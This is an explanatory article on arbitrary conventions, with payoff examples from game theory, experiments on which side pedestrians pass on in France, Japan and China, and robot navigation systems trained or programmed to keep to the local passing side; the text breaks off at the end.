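# Arbitrary conventions and coordination between AI agents and humans sharing a space

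## What a convention is and why an arbitrary one is worth following

A convention is a regular way of acting that members of a group follow because they expect one another to follow it, even though another way would have worked. Driving on the right is a convention, and so is using the word "dog" for dogs. Philosophers and economists have mostly studied conventions among people. But robots, self-driving cars and programs now work among people too, and their designers have to decide what such an agent (anything that chooses actions, whether a person or a machine) should do about a rule whose only merit is that others follow it. The agent should usually follow the rule, as the example of two walkers in a corridor shows.

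The walkers come towards each other down the middle, and neither has time to speak. If both keep to their own right, they pass. If both keep to their own left, they pass just as well. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they end up on the same side of the corridor, face to face. Give each walker 1 for passing and 0 for a block:

| | Second walker keeps right | Second walker keeps left |
|---|---|---|
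| **First walker keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First walker keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell lists the first walker's payoff, then the second walker's. Swapping "right" and "left" throughout leaves the table unchanged, so neither side is better in itself.

Suppose that a share p of the people in the building keep right (researchers have measured such shares among real pedestrians), and that a newcomer cannot tell which side an approaching person will take. A newcomer who always keeps right scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an average of p. One who always keeps left averages 1 − p, and one who tosses a coin averages ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. With p = 0.8, these averages are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. With p = 0.2, the first two are swapped, because the advantage of keeping right comes entirely from what other people do.

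The corridor is a coordination game, a situation in which each party does best by matching its choice to the others' choices and more than one match would work. Each match is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. Choices can match without being the same. When a telephone call drops, for example, one party has to call back while the other waits. The parties' interests can also partly conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a version of the telephone game in which the party who calls back pays for the call and gets 1, the party who waits gets 2, and both get 0 if both call or both wait. Each would rather wait, but would pay for the call rather than not talk.

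How confident an agent must be in its partner's choice before doing its part depends on how bad each wrong guess would be. In the corridor, any probability above 0.5 is enough, because a wrong guess is equally bad on either side. *Convention*, the 1969 book by the philosopher David Lewis from which most later work on the subject starts, gives a game in which one wrong guess is much worse than the other. An agent gets 3 if it and its partner both take option A, and 1 if both take option B. It gets 0 if it takes B while the partner takes A, and −26 if it takes A while the partner takes B. If the agent thinks the partner will take A with probability q, its expected score is 3q − 26(1 − q) for A and 1 − q for B, so A is the better choice only when q is above 0.9. At q = 0.8, the agent should take B, even though the best outcome is for both to take A.

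### Lewis's definition

Lewis's definition of convention also requires common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) introduces the idea with a class whose instructor is going to be late. If every student has heard this privately, all of them know it, but each may think that nobody else does. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

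The definition applies to a regularity in the way the members of a population behave in a situation that keeps recurring. The regularity is a convention if the following five things are true in every instance of the situation, and if it is common knowledge in the population that they are:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity. In the corridor, everyone keeps right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
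3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions. All the walkers would rather pass than block each other.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is another regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it. In the corridor this is keeping left.

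Clause 4 requires more than an equilibrium, because it covers what each person wants the others to do as well as what each wants to do. Lewis contrasts this with a party whose guests dress like the majority but enjoy having a few oddly dressed people to sneer at. No guest gains by being the only one to change clothes, so dressing alike is an equilibrium. But it isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because the guests would be glad to see somebody else dress differently.

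Clause 1 is so strict that a building where 80 people in 100 keep right fails it. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow exceptions, and accepted that a regularity can be more or less conventional. The next person who walks in scores an average of 0.8 by keeping right and 0.2 by keeping left, whether or not 80 in 100 is enough for a convention.

### What "arbitrary" means

Clause 5 introduces arbitrariness. A convention is arbitrary when at least one alternative would have worked about as well if everyone had followed it. The alternative can be somewhat worse. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back. The called party, or the older of the two, could have done so instead. Either rule would have been slightly less convenient, since the original caller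 may still remember the number, but the inconvenience was small compared with the benefit of having a rule.

People can follow an arbitrary convention without knowing that it is arbitrary. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. The language is still conventional, because it arose by historical accident and its speakers could have learned another that served them as well, with similar effort. On Burge's view, arbitrariness depends on the situation, not on what people believe about it. This matters for machines because an agent trained to keep right may have no representation of keeping left.

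An arbitrary convention can still be important. If a mismatch in the corridor table gives each party −10 instead of 0, then with p = 0.8, keeping right averages 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, keeping left averages 0.2 − 8 = −7.8, and tossing a coin averages −4.5. The two sides are still interchangeable, but the gap between right and left grows from 0.6 to 6.6. A driver who drives on the left side of the road in the United States may kill someone in a head-on collision, although driving on the left would be safe if everyone did it.

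### Focal points and precedent

The payoffs are the same on both sides, so they give a group no reason to settle on one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory, which tries to choose between equilibria by reasoning alone, has the players of such a symmetrical game choose at random, so two people in a corridor would block each other half the time. People often do much better. The economist Thomas Schelling asked subjects when and where in New York they would try to meet a friend on a given day if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an option a focal point. People pick it without communicating because it stands out to all of them.

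Lewis observes that a focal point might even be a uniquely bad option, so long as the parties notice what makes it unique and expect one another to notice it too. Because a focal point depends on what stands out to a particular population, it is hard to work out from outside, and an agent to whom something else stands out will choose a different option and fail to coordinate.

Neither side of a corridor stands out on its own the way Grand Central does as a meeting place. Usually one side stands out because of precedent, since people kept right last time and it worked. Lewis treats precedent as another source of salience, and one that reinforces itself, because each success adds to the cases on which people base their next expectation. People do not need to have seen the same cases. A driver who has crossed the United States and met only people driving on the right can infer that the stranger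 in the oncoming car has had much the same experience.

Precedent works only if people agree on what counts as doing the same thing again. Suppose I rang you yesterday, the line went dead, and I called back. Today you ring me and the line goes dead again. Yesterday's case fits both the rule "I call back" and the rule "the original caller calls back", but under the first I should call today, and under the second you should. More cases would settle this choice, but any history will still fit more than one rule. The economist Robert Sugden raises this problem against theories in which people simply learn a convention from experience. He argues that two learners can extend the same history in different ways, so they need a shared sense of which patterns are natural before they can use it. People mostly share that sense, but a machine that has learned from the same history may not.

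### Norms, laws and courtesies

A social norm is a rule that people expect one another to follow, and they disapprove of or punish anyone who breaks it. In an example of Sugden's, two academics swap houses for a sabbatical. Each expects the other to leave the house in good order and would be angry to come home to a mess, but each would find it easier to leave a mess, whether or not the other does. Their expectation is a social norm, but it doesn't solve a matching problem like the one in the corridor.

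A law backs a convention with penalties imposed by an authority. The American highway patrol stops people who drive on the left. Lewis remarks that this makes no important difference to a driver's choice, because he would drive on the left if everyone else did, even with the patrol there. A courtesy, unlike a convention, doesn't depend on what people regularly do. Standing aside for someone with a heavy suitcase helps that person whichever side people in the building normally keep to.

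A single rule can be several of these at once, and conventions tend to turn into norms. Lewis's explanation is that someone who breaks a convention acts against the preferences of others and their own, and so invites reproach or distrust. Experiments partly support this. Guala and Mittone (2010), in *How history and convention create norms*, report laboratory data in which this normative pull increased compliance and kept behaviour steady when incentives changed. *An Experimental Study of Conventions and Norms* reports that conventions in simple coordination games gained a normative force of their own as the games were repeated, and that the resulting habits were stronger than self-interest would produce. Guala (2013), in *The normativity of Lewis conventions*, concludes that Lewis's model, which has no norms built into it, misses something about real conventions. These findings come from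 games between people. They make it likely that a robot on the wrong side of a corridor will annoy people as well as obstruct them, but they do not measure how much.

### Two objections

The common-knowledge condition has drawn much criticism. Nobody holds an endless series of beliefs about other people's beliefs, and two strangers in a corridor have never heard a public announcement about which side to take. Lewis grants the first point and thinks people rarely have expectations beyond about the fourth level ("I expect that you expect that I expect that you expect that I will keep right"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires only that people have reasons for these beliefs, which they can have without forming the beliefs.

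A finite basis is enough to supply those reasons. Everyone must have reason to believe some fact. That fact must give each person reason to think that everyone else has reason to believe it too, and reason to expect that people will keep right. If everyone also draws the same conclusions from the same evidence, and has reason to think that everyone does, the endless series of reasons follows. The fact that people have walked in the same town for years might be such a basis.

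This reply gets rid of the infinite stack, but it helps less with a large and mixed population, where people may well doubt that others have the same evidence. That doubt doesn't matter for choosing a passing side, because the newcomer needs only good grounds for thinking that p is above 0.5, and can get them by watching and counting. The condition may belong in a definition of convention even if an agent doesn't have to meet it to follow one.

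The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects on different grounds. In Lewis's account, each person conforms because of private preferences and expectations that happen to interlock. Gilbert argues that a convention binds people together and so entitles them to hold one another to it. She gives the example of a social circle with a convention of sending a thank-you note after a dinner party. Even when hardly anyone sends the note, the convention may persist, and people may still say that one really ought to send it. Under Lewis's account, a practice that so few people follow is not a convention.

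Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, thinks the missing element is joint commitment. Two or more people are jointly committed when each has openly expressed readiness to commit them all as one, and all of them know this. After that, no party can withdraw alone, and each has the standing to demand that the others do their part and to rebuke them if they fail. If Anna and Marco are jointly committed to waiting for Roberta, Anna has the standing to tell Marco not to walk away, which she would not have if she merely preferred that he stay.

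Lewis replies with the argument about reproach, that people will come to treat their conventions as norms anyway. Gilbert answers that a convention can tend to become a norm without being one, since rational people could keep up a convention of Lewis's kind without ever rebuking anyone. In *Social Convention Revisited*, Gilbert (2008) takes a softer line, holding that the two accounts are compatible and that anyone who wants to understand social order should consider both. That seems right for shared spaces. Strangers who pass in a corridor have made no commitment to each other, and the preferences and expectations in Lewis's account explain what they do. Gilbert's account explains more when people protest a breach as a wrong done to them.

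### Conventions with oneself, and conventions that machines learn

Lewis and Gilbert both write about conventions in groups, but Cailin O'Connor's *Convention for One* (2026) argues that a single person can have them too, between past and future selves. In one example, Kate takes a pill during the night and cannot remember in the morning whether she took it, so she starts tipping the bottle over as a sign to her later self. The sign is arbitrary, since upright could just as well have meant "taken", and it works only because the earlier and later Kate read it the same way. In another, Tori feeds her three cats once a day, always just before bed, so that she doesn't have to remember what she did in the morning. O'Connor admits that there is no decisive answer to someone who insists that conventions are social by definition, and that many of these cases would not count as conventions on Gilbert's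 account, because nobody is wronged when Tori changes her routine.

A machine can have a convention with itself more literally, because its trainers can run two copies of it at once. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought a high reward. In self-play, the agent's partners are copies of itself or other agents that learn alongside it. In behavioural cloning, the agent learns to copy recorded actions, such as those of people filmed in corridors, and receives no reward.

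Self-play in the corridor can end on either side. A simple model of this is replicator dynamics, in which the share of a strategy grows in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the average payoff. If a share p of the population keeps right, the payoff for keeping right is p and the average payoff is p² + (1 − p)², so p changes at the rate p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This rate is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so a population that starts at 0.51 drifts to all right and one that starts at 0.49 drifts to all left. The philosopher Brian Skyrms found the same pattern in games where players have to agree on the meaning of signals, and concluded that the choice of system is "a matter of chance, not of salience". Actual training algorithms are more complicated than this model of whole populations, but they too can settle on either side, because the reward is 1 on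 both and no human takes part in the training. An agent that has settled on the left scores a perfect 1 with its copies but 0.2 in the building where 80 in 100 keep right. Researchers have seen self-play agents in simulated traffic learn to drive on the wrong side of the road.

Behavioural cloning avoids that accident because the recordings already contain the human convention. But if people keep right in 80 encounters out of 100 and the clone copies that mix, it passes smoothly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is worse than the 0.8 it would get by always keeping right. A clone trained on recordings from a town where people keep left will also keep left in other towns.

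## Two people meeting in a corridor

The building where 80 people in 100 keep right is an invented example, but an experiment in a Bordeaux hospital corridor found a similar share. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, had people walk towards each other there, and 81% of them moved to the right to pass. That figure comes from *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* (Moussaïd, Kapadia and colleagues, 2016), which describes a later repeat of the experiment on computers.

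### The Bordeaux experiment

Twenty women and twenty men aged 18 to 30 took part without knowing the experiment's purpose. The corridor was 7.88 m long and 1.75 m wide. Three cameras tracked coloured table-tennis balls worn on each person's shoulders. In the first condition, one person walked back and forth alone. In the second, the walker had to go round a person standing still in the middle. In the third, two people set off from opposite ends at a signal and met in the centre.

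People walking alone moved at about 1.29 m/s on average and took roughly half a second to adjust to that speed. The researchers subtracted this behaviour, and an estimate of how strongly walls repel people, from the paths in the second condition. This left the effect of the other person, which they mapped by that person's position. Walkers kept the same speed and only changed direction when the other person was off to one side, but slowed down markedly when the person was straight ahead. The researchers named the area straight ahead the decision zone, because a walker has to choose left or right when someone is there, rather than just veer a little further away.

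Walkers had a slight preference for passing a standing person on the right, and a much stronger one when both people were moving. A purely bodily habit, such as pushing off harder with one leg, should produce the same preference in both cases. A convention is more useful when both people are moving, because their choices of side have to match, while a standing person is equally easy to pass on either side.

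The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If each of two walkers picks the right with probability 0.67, and pairs who block each other pick again until they match, they will pass on the right with probability 0.67² / (0.67² + 0.33²), or about 0.80. Mutual adjustment can therefore turn a two-in-three preference into a four-in-five majority, whatever caused the preference. The experiment shows that two people settle on a side together, but explaining why they tend to choose the right requires other evidence.

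### From a small bias to two lanes

Moussaïd and colleagues built their results into a social force model, which treats a walker's acceleration as the sum of a push towards the destination, a push away from the walls and a push caused by the other person. The push caused by the other person fades with distance d in proportion to e^(−d/B), where B is larger when the two approach each other faster. It slows the walker and turns them away from the side the other person is on. The sign of an angle θ indicates that side, with positive meaning left.

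If the other person is exactly ahead, θ is zero and the model favors neither side. The researchers therefore replaced θ with θ + Bε and set ε to 0.005. With their fitted values, B is about 2.2 m for two people approaching each other at 1.3 m/s each, which adds about 0.6 degrees to the angle. The addition is about 0.4 degrees when a walker approaches someone standing still. So a simulated walker reacts as if the other person were a fraction of a degree further left, and turns right. This one term reproduced both the slight preference and the strong one. For Japan, where earlier work had reported a preference for the left, the researchers say ε should be negative.

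To see what such a bias does in a crowd, they filmed a pedestrian street in Bordeaux from above for half an hour and tracked 2,670 people. People walking in opposite directions had formed two lanes, each keeping to its own right. Simulated crowds with the same bias produced the same pattern. The pattern did not appear when all the simulated walkers went the same way, and it almost vanished when there were few of them, so the bias needs frequent encounters to have much effect. People shift slightly to the right at each encounter, and those who end up behind someone going their way no longer have anyone to avoid. Models without a side bias also produce lanes, but the lanes can form on either side.

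Zanlungo, Ikeda and Kanda (2012), in *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model*, tested this kind of model on Japanese walkers. They used laser sensors to track people for about six hours in underground corridors in Osaka. People kept strongly to their left and tended to overtake on the right, nearer the middle. Tilting the other person's position, as in the Bordeaux model, gets overtaking wrong because it turns a walker to the same side whether the person ahead is approaching or just slower. Zanlungo and colleagues tilted the other person's velocity instead. Their model steers each simulated walker as if an oncoming person will veer to that person's own left, so the walker moves to its own left too.

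The version with the tilted velocity is close to the second clause of Lewis's definition of convention, that everyone expects everyone else to conform. In the better of the two collision models tested, the mismatch with the Osaka data fell from 0.059 without a side bias to 0.037 with the tilted position and 0.032 with the tilted velocity. Most of the improvement came from adding a side bias in either form. The better fit of the tilted velocity makes it plausible that people expect others to conform, but they could produce the same paths by habit.

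### How one side gets a majority

People in Bordeaux tend to step right and people in Osaka tend to step left, which none of these models explains. They may have learned to. Helbing's *A Mathematical Model for the Behavior of Pedestrians* gives each walker a probability p of going right when both ways round are about equally long. The further p is from 0.5, the more often two walkers both go right or both go left, so a shared preference helps everyone, whichever side it favours.

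*Collective information processing and pattern formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (Moussaïd, Garnier and colleagues, 2009) describes how a population could acquire a convention for which side to pass on. At first, people go left or right equally often. When a walker avoids a collision by moving to one side, they become more likely to choose that side again. A small chance majority then grows, as it does under the replicator dynamics in the previous section, but here it grows because individuals change their habits.

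On this account, separate populations should settle on different sides, as they seem to have done. It also implies that lanes form whenever enough people walk in opposite directions, without anyone needing to remember anything, whereas a side preference builds up slowly over many encounters. Once the preference exists, people can learn it by imitation, so a child born in Bordeaux doesn't have to develop it from scratch.

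None of the researchers in these studies observed a preference forming from nothing. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues suggested looking for one in a densely populated place without cars, or in young children, but did neither. The evidence for the learning account is that it explains the pattern across countries and that its mechanism works in simulations.

The simulations also suggest that a crowd with mixed preferences can fail to settle on a common side if walkers pay too little attention to one another. Morton and Hendy (2018), in *Symmetry Breaking in Pedestrian Dynamics*, put 60 simulated walkers with mixed preferences into a corridor, as might happen when visitors from several countries share an airport. Each walker weighed its own preference against the sides that others nearby were taking. When walkers gave others' choices more than about 1.2 times the weight of their own preference,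 the crowd could agree on a side, in one run within ten seconds. When they gave others' choices much less weight, the crowd stayed disordered. When walking speeds varied a lot, the agreed side sometimes flipped. If 90% of the walkers preferred the same side, however, orderly lanes formed even when they paid little attention to one another.

### Bodies and driving habits

People are not perfectly symmetrical, so a preference for the right might be built in. Healthy people, for instance, tend to place the middle of a distant object slightly too far to the right. Or people might walk on the side they drive on. Thomas, Churches and colleagues (2017) examined both possibilities in *An investigation of left/right driving rules on deviations while walking*, with 36 students in Australia, where people drive on the left, and 34 in Switzerland, where they drive on the right. Each student carried a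 tray of six nearly full cups of water through a doorway 80 cm wide, starting with the foot the experimenters named.

The Swiss passed an average of 6.4 mm to the right of centre. The Australians averaged 1.3 mm to the right, too little to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two countries was not statistically significant either. The starting foot had a clearer effect, probably because the upper body sways over the foot that is coming down. Thomas and colleagues suggest that driving adds a little to a built-in rightward bias, which is consistent with their data but hardly established by them. The walkers also met nobody coming the other way. Getting past another person requires a shift of about the width of a shoulder, so a 6 mm drift could at most decide a choice that was otherwise even. If a bodily bias shared by all people decided that choice, people everywhere should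 favour the same side, but people in Osaka walk on the left.

The virtual replication of the Bordeaux experiment makes an explanation based on gait even less likely. The participants, in Switzerland, sat at screens and steered with a mouse and keyboard, so they had no starting foot and no sway. They still passed on the right in more than 95% of encounters, so the preference persists without walking. A bias in attention or a habit from driving could still explain it. The result doesn't show that the preference is stronger on a screen than in a corridor, because one group was Swiss and the other French.

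In *Go left or right?* (2019), Xiao, Gao and colleagues looked for physical differences between people who choose different sides. In Beijing, they placed up to 64 people around a circle and had everyone walk to the opposite point at once, so their direct routes crossed in the middle. People went round on the right in 68.75% of the 960 recorded walks. Neither gender nor height had a significant effect, and there were only three left-handers, too few to show much about handedness.

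But people differed from one another. If everyone had gone right with probability 0.6875, only about 1 person in 280 would have done so in all of their roughly 15 runs, but 5 of the 64 did, and one person always went left. Those who went right arrived significantly sooner in four of the eight set-ups. Xiao and colleagues think this is because fewer people were in their way, which is the advantage the learning account depends on.

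Driving is harder to rule out than the body as an explanation for which side people walk on. In *ACME*, a collection of robot and pedestrian recordings from five countries, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the United States, Spain and Germany as places where people walk on the right, and Singapore, Japan and India as places where they walk on the left. They treat this as well known and do not measure it, but the walking side they list matches the driving side in all six countries. The main exception is Britain, where people drive on the left but observers have reported pedestrians keeping right in some areas. Morton and Hendy also cite press reports that people in Osaka and Tokyo favour opposite sides, although both cities have the same traffic rules.

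The driving rule may well influence which side people walk on, but it does not fix it. If it does have an influence, traffic is one of the precedents that make a side stand out. The walking side would still be a convention, because people in each country could have walked on the other side if everyone else had.

### When the oncoming party is a robot

All this evidence concerns people who meet people, or figures that people control. In *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction*, Yamauchi, Tamura and colleagues (2025) tested whether people show the same preference when they meet a robot. Students at a Japanese university walked towards a goal while a wheeled robot drove at them at 0.5 m/s from one of five directions. When it came from straight ahead, the 15 students in the analysis went right 43% of the time on average. Nine tended to go left and six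 right, and the researchers found no significant bias overall.

People seem to treat objects in much the same way. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), people in Japan walking round a box in a corridor turned left 53% to 63% of the time, with 32 people for each kind of box. Yamauchi and colleagues also cite a virtual-reality experiment by Souza Silva and others, in which people went right 75% of the time when a virtual human came straight at them, but 55% when it was a cylinder.

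People may still have a convention for robots. With only 15 students, who differed so much, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 59% to the right, so a leftward majority of 70% is still possible. The robot also drove straight ahead whatever the student did. In Bordeaux, the strong preference appeared only when both people were adjusting, and a robot that never adjusts may be more like the person standing still.

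In *Evaluating the comfort of robot paths in varying-width corridors*, Japanese participants who judged robot paths rarely mentioned walking on the left, but the path they most often preferred stayed on the left. The study did not test a mirror image of that path, so it doesn't settle whether the side mattered to them.

A robot can still avoid a person when no convention lets it predict which side they will take. Yamauchi and colleagues noticed that the students twisted at the waist before moving sideways, and programmed the robot to use the twist to predict their direction. In a later test, the robot misjudged the direction in 4.4% of trials when the person wore a motion tracker, and in 15.4% when it relied on a camera.

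However, people were less comfortable when the robot waited for the cue than when it moved aside immediately. In an experiment with 19 students, comfort averaged 6.2 out of 7 when the robot began to move aside at the very start, before the student had shown any direction, and 4.7 when it turned early in the twist. It averaged 3.6 when the robot stopped and 2.8 when it drove straight on. According to the researchers, a robot that moves aside at once lets the person walk straight ahead without choosing a side.

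## A robot trained to pass on the right

A robot can move aside for one person in an open room, but in a crowd it may have nowhere to move unless people make space. If it does not expect them to, it may stop. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the robot's planning program rates every way forward as unsafe, even though people in the same crowd are getting through.

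### Why robots freeze

One cause is uncertainty about where people will walk. If a robot allows for an approaching person drifting sideways at up to 0.3 m/s in either direction, then in three seconds that person could be anywhere in a strip 1.8 m wide. That is wider than the Bordeaux corridor, and a few such strips would cover a whole room.

Better prediction helps a robot move through a crowd, but even perfect prediction isn't enough if the robot treats people's paths as fixed, because people adjust their paths to whoever is near. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) considers a robot that knows in advance exactly where each person will walk. If several people come towards it shoulder to shoulder, their paths leave no gap, so the robot goes all the way round them, although they would have let it through. In one cafeteria trial, a robot that treated people's paths as fixed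 swerved so far to make way for them that it hit the wall, while the people were passing between one another.

Trautman's remedy is to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's. The program starts with a separate prediction for each agent, then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair of agents at every future moment. For two agents at distance d, the factor is 1 − αe^(−d/2h²), where h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty for being close. The factor is close to 1 when the agents are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they touch. Combinations that include a collision become unlikely, and those in which both agents move over a little become likely. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination, then observes the scene again and repeats the calculation.

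Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, with 488 completed runs of 6 m each. The best version of the planner, which also predicted where each person was heading, did about as well as a human operator with a remote control at densities near one person per square metre. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A team member had to stay within a few metres of the robot for safety, which probably affected how people behaved, but this applied to every method. People also had to notice the robot before they could cooperate with it, and they hardly saw the first version of the robot at densities above 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers therefore gave it a body the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

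Later planners have reduced freezing in other ways. *Frozone* (2020) steers a robot away from areas where it is likely to get stuck, but concludes that freezing cannot be ruled out without human cooperation.

### Why cooperation needs a side

Trautman's factor depends only on the distance between two agents. A plan in which the robot and an oncoming person both step to their right has the same distances as its mirror image, in which both step to their left, so the factor is the same for both. If the person is straight ahead and the space is symmetrical, the two plans are equally probable. The robot can then expect the person to make room without knowing on which side.

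Because the robot recalculates after every step, the person's first movement will usually break the tie. But then the robot has to wait for that movement, and the Japanese students in the previous section were less comfortable with a robot that waited than with one that moved aside at once. If the robot and the person already keep to the same side, neither has to wait.

### The side that agents chose for themselves

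*Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed how to train a robot to pass people on a chosen side. It builds on the group's earlier system, CADRL, in which simulated agents learn to walk past each other by reinforcement learning. Each agent sees the other's position, velocity and size, but not its goal. An agent is rewarded for reaching its own goal quickly and penalized for collisions and near misses. Each agent assumes that the other follows the same policy (the rule that turns what an agent sees into an action), so this is a form of self-play.

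The reward had no term for left or right, but the agents still learned to pass on the right when two identical agents had to swap places. They kept to the right when one started slightly off the centre line, and switched to the left only when the offset made that route clearly shorter.

A person could not have relied on this convention, though. When the two agents differed in size and preferred speed, they passed on the left. The network takes in size and speed as well as position, so the tie-break it learns need not depend on position alone, as the human rule does. The side also depended on the network's starting values and on which practice encounters the training program generated. A later version, trained with up to four agents at once, mostly passed oncoming agents on the right but also tended to overtake on the right, which mixes the right-hand rule with the left-hand one.

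Chen and colleagues suggest that human conventions may likewise emerge from people avoiding one another efficiently. But their simulations do not explain why people pass on the same side regardless of the other walker's size or speed, since the simulated agents did not do this.

### A penalty for the wrong side

The new system, SA-CADRL (the first two letters stand for "socially aware"), adds a second term to the reward:

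R_norm = q if the two agents' configuration lies in S_pass, S_ovtk or S_cross, and 0 otherwise.

Here q is a fixed penalty, and the three sets are zones in which an agent is breaking the right-hand rule. They use the agent's own point of view, with its goal straight ahead:

- **Passing (S_pass).** Another agent is 1 to 4 m ahead and up to 2 m to the right, and its heading differs by more than 135 degrees, so it is coming the other way. An agent that passes on the right has the other on its left and stays out of this zone.
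- **Overtaking (S_ovtk).** A slower agent is up to 3 m ahead and up to 1 m to the left, with a heading within 45 degrees. Overtaking on the left keeps the slower agent on the right.
- **Crossing (S_cross).** Another agent is within 2 m and is moving across from left to right, at 45 to 135 degrees to the agent's own heading. A further condition on their relative velocity picks out one of the two ways of getting past each other.

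The penalty does not apply near the end of a trip. For example, the passing zone counts only while the agent is more than 3 m from its goal.

The zones mark violations and can be rough, because the behaviour the researchers want lies outside them. With the original zones, training converged within 700 episodes (rounds of practice), and the agents passed on the right in all the validation tests. With zones 30% smaller, training took 1,250 episodes but led to much the same behaviour. Larger zones could make training unstable.

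In the corridor game from the first section, a small penalty for passing on the left can be enough to move a population to the right, but it may also fail. Suppose passing on the left now scores 0.9 instead of 1. If a share p of agents keep right, keeping right averages p and keeping left averages 0.9(1 − p), and the two are equal when p is about 0.47. A population that starts evenly split will drift to the right, but one with only 40% on the right will still drift to the left. Everyone scores higher if all keep right than if all keep left, but all keeping left is still an equilibrium.

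SA-CADRL's agents could get stuck in a similar way. Some still passed on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes. A path can have a few hundred steps, and random changes to single steps rarely turn a left pass into a right one. The researchers therefore mirrored some of the practice paths, turning passes on one side into passes on the other, so that the network could learn the value of both.

To get a left-hand policy, they also mirrored the zones and retrained from the same starting values. The table gives the percentage of simulated paths that fitted the right-hand rule when two agents met, in 200 random test cases balanced between left and right.

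| Training | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side penalty | 90 | 68 | 37 |
| Right-hand penalty | 98 | 85 | 83 |
| Left-hand penalty | 2 | 15 | 14 |

In perfectly symmetrical encounters, the trained agents always chose the intended side. In the random cases, they sometimes broke the rule because following it would have taken them a longer way. The average delay, compared with walking straight to the goal, was 0.27 seconds without the penalty and about 0.3 seconds with it.

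Chen and colleagues then put the right-hand policy on a wheeled robot and sent it through a campus building ten times at about walking speed. Around ten people a minute, students and visitors going about their day, came within 2 m of it. The safety driver who followed the robot never had to step in, and the researchers report that it generally kept to the rule. They did not run the left-hand policy in the same building or ask anyone for an opinion, so the trial shows the robot could travel safely among people, but not how much the choice of side contributed.

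### Writing the rule by hand or learning it from people

A designer who knows the local rule can also build it directly into the robot's planner. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) did this for a delivery robot in Japanese apartment buildings. The robot drives down the middle of a hallway until it detects someone coming within 8 m, then moves to the left. A map of the building gives a lane direction for every 5 cm square, and the planner gives each small piece of a possible route a penalty of 0.5 − 0.5 v·d, where v and d are unit vectors for the lane direction and the direction of travel. The penalty is 0 along the lane, 0.5 across it and 1 against it.

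Among 41 participants, this robot scored 5.15 out of 7 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness, significantly better than robots that kept a constant speed, slowed down or stopped. Every robot in the study drove on the left, so people preferred this one for its early move to the side. At blind corners, where the robot could not see people from far away, the early move brought no significant advantage.

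Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. The designer lists features of a path, such as its length, its distance from other people and the side on which it passes them. The program then finds a weight for each feature so that the model's predicted paths have the same average feature values as the recorded ones.

In a common version of the method, the probability of a path is proportional to e raised to its total score. If two paths differ only in side, and passing on the right adds a weight θ to the score, the share of right-hand passes is p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ), so θ = ln(p/(1 − p)). In Bordeaux, where 81% of passes were on the right, θ is 1.45. It would be −1.45 in a town where 81% of passes were on the left, and 0 in a town with no preference. A robot that always takes the highest-scoring path would then pass on the right every time in Bordeaux.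 A robot that chooses paths at random with these probabilities would still pass on the left 19% of the time, which is the same weakness the behavioural clone in the first section has.

In 2016, Henrik Kretzschmar and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to robots moving among pedestrians. Chen and colleagues describe the method as learning probabilities for the paths of everyone nearby jointly, which suits a convention because two walkers settle on a side together. They object that it requires a lot of computation and may need to know people's goals, which a robot cannot see. They add that the features of human paths vary a lot between people, and even between two walks by the same person, so weights learned in one place may not suit another.

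That objection matters more for details such as how far to swerve than for the passing side, since there are only two sides and counting encounters can show which is more common. If the designers already know the local side, specifying it directly takes less work and is more reliable. Learning from recordings is more useful when the local rule is uncertain or varies between kinds of space.

None of these robots would switch sides on its own if moved to a country where people pass on the other side. Shiba and colleagues' robot would need only a small edit to reverse its lane directions, but someone would have to know to make it. SA-CADRL would need mirrored zones and retraining, and training the four-agent version took about nine hours for 3,000 episodes. A robot with weights from inverse reinforcement learning would keep using the old side until someone recorded people in the new country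 and refitted the weights.

### One side per country is too simple

The ACME recordings by Marpally and colleagues include about 29 hours of data from robots steered by people and over 43 hours of overhead video of pedestrians. For every two walkers who came within 4 m of each other, the researchers noted the direction from one to the other when they were closest. People in Germany and the United States clearly tended to pass on the right. People in Japan and Singapore showed a less clear tendency to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, and an even weaker one in narrow corridors.

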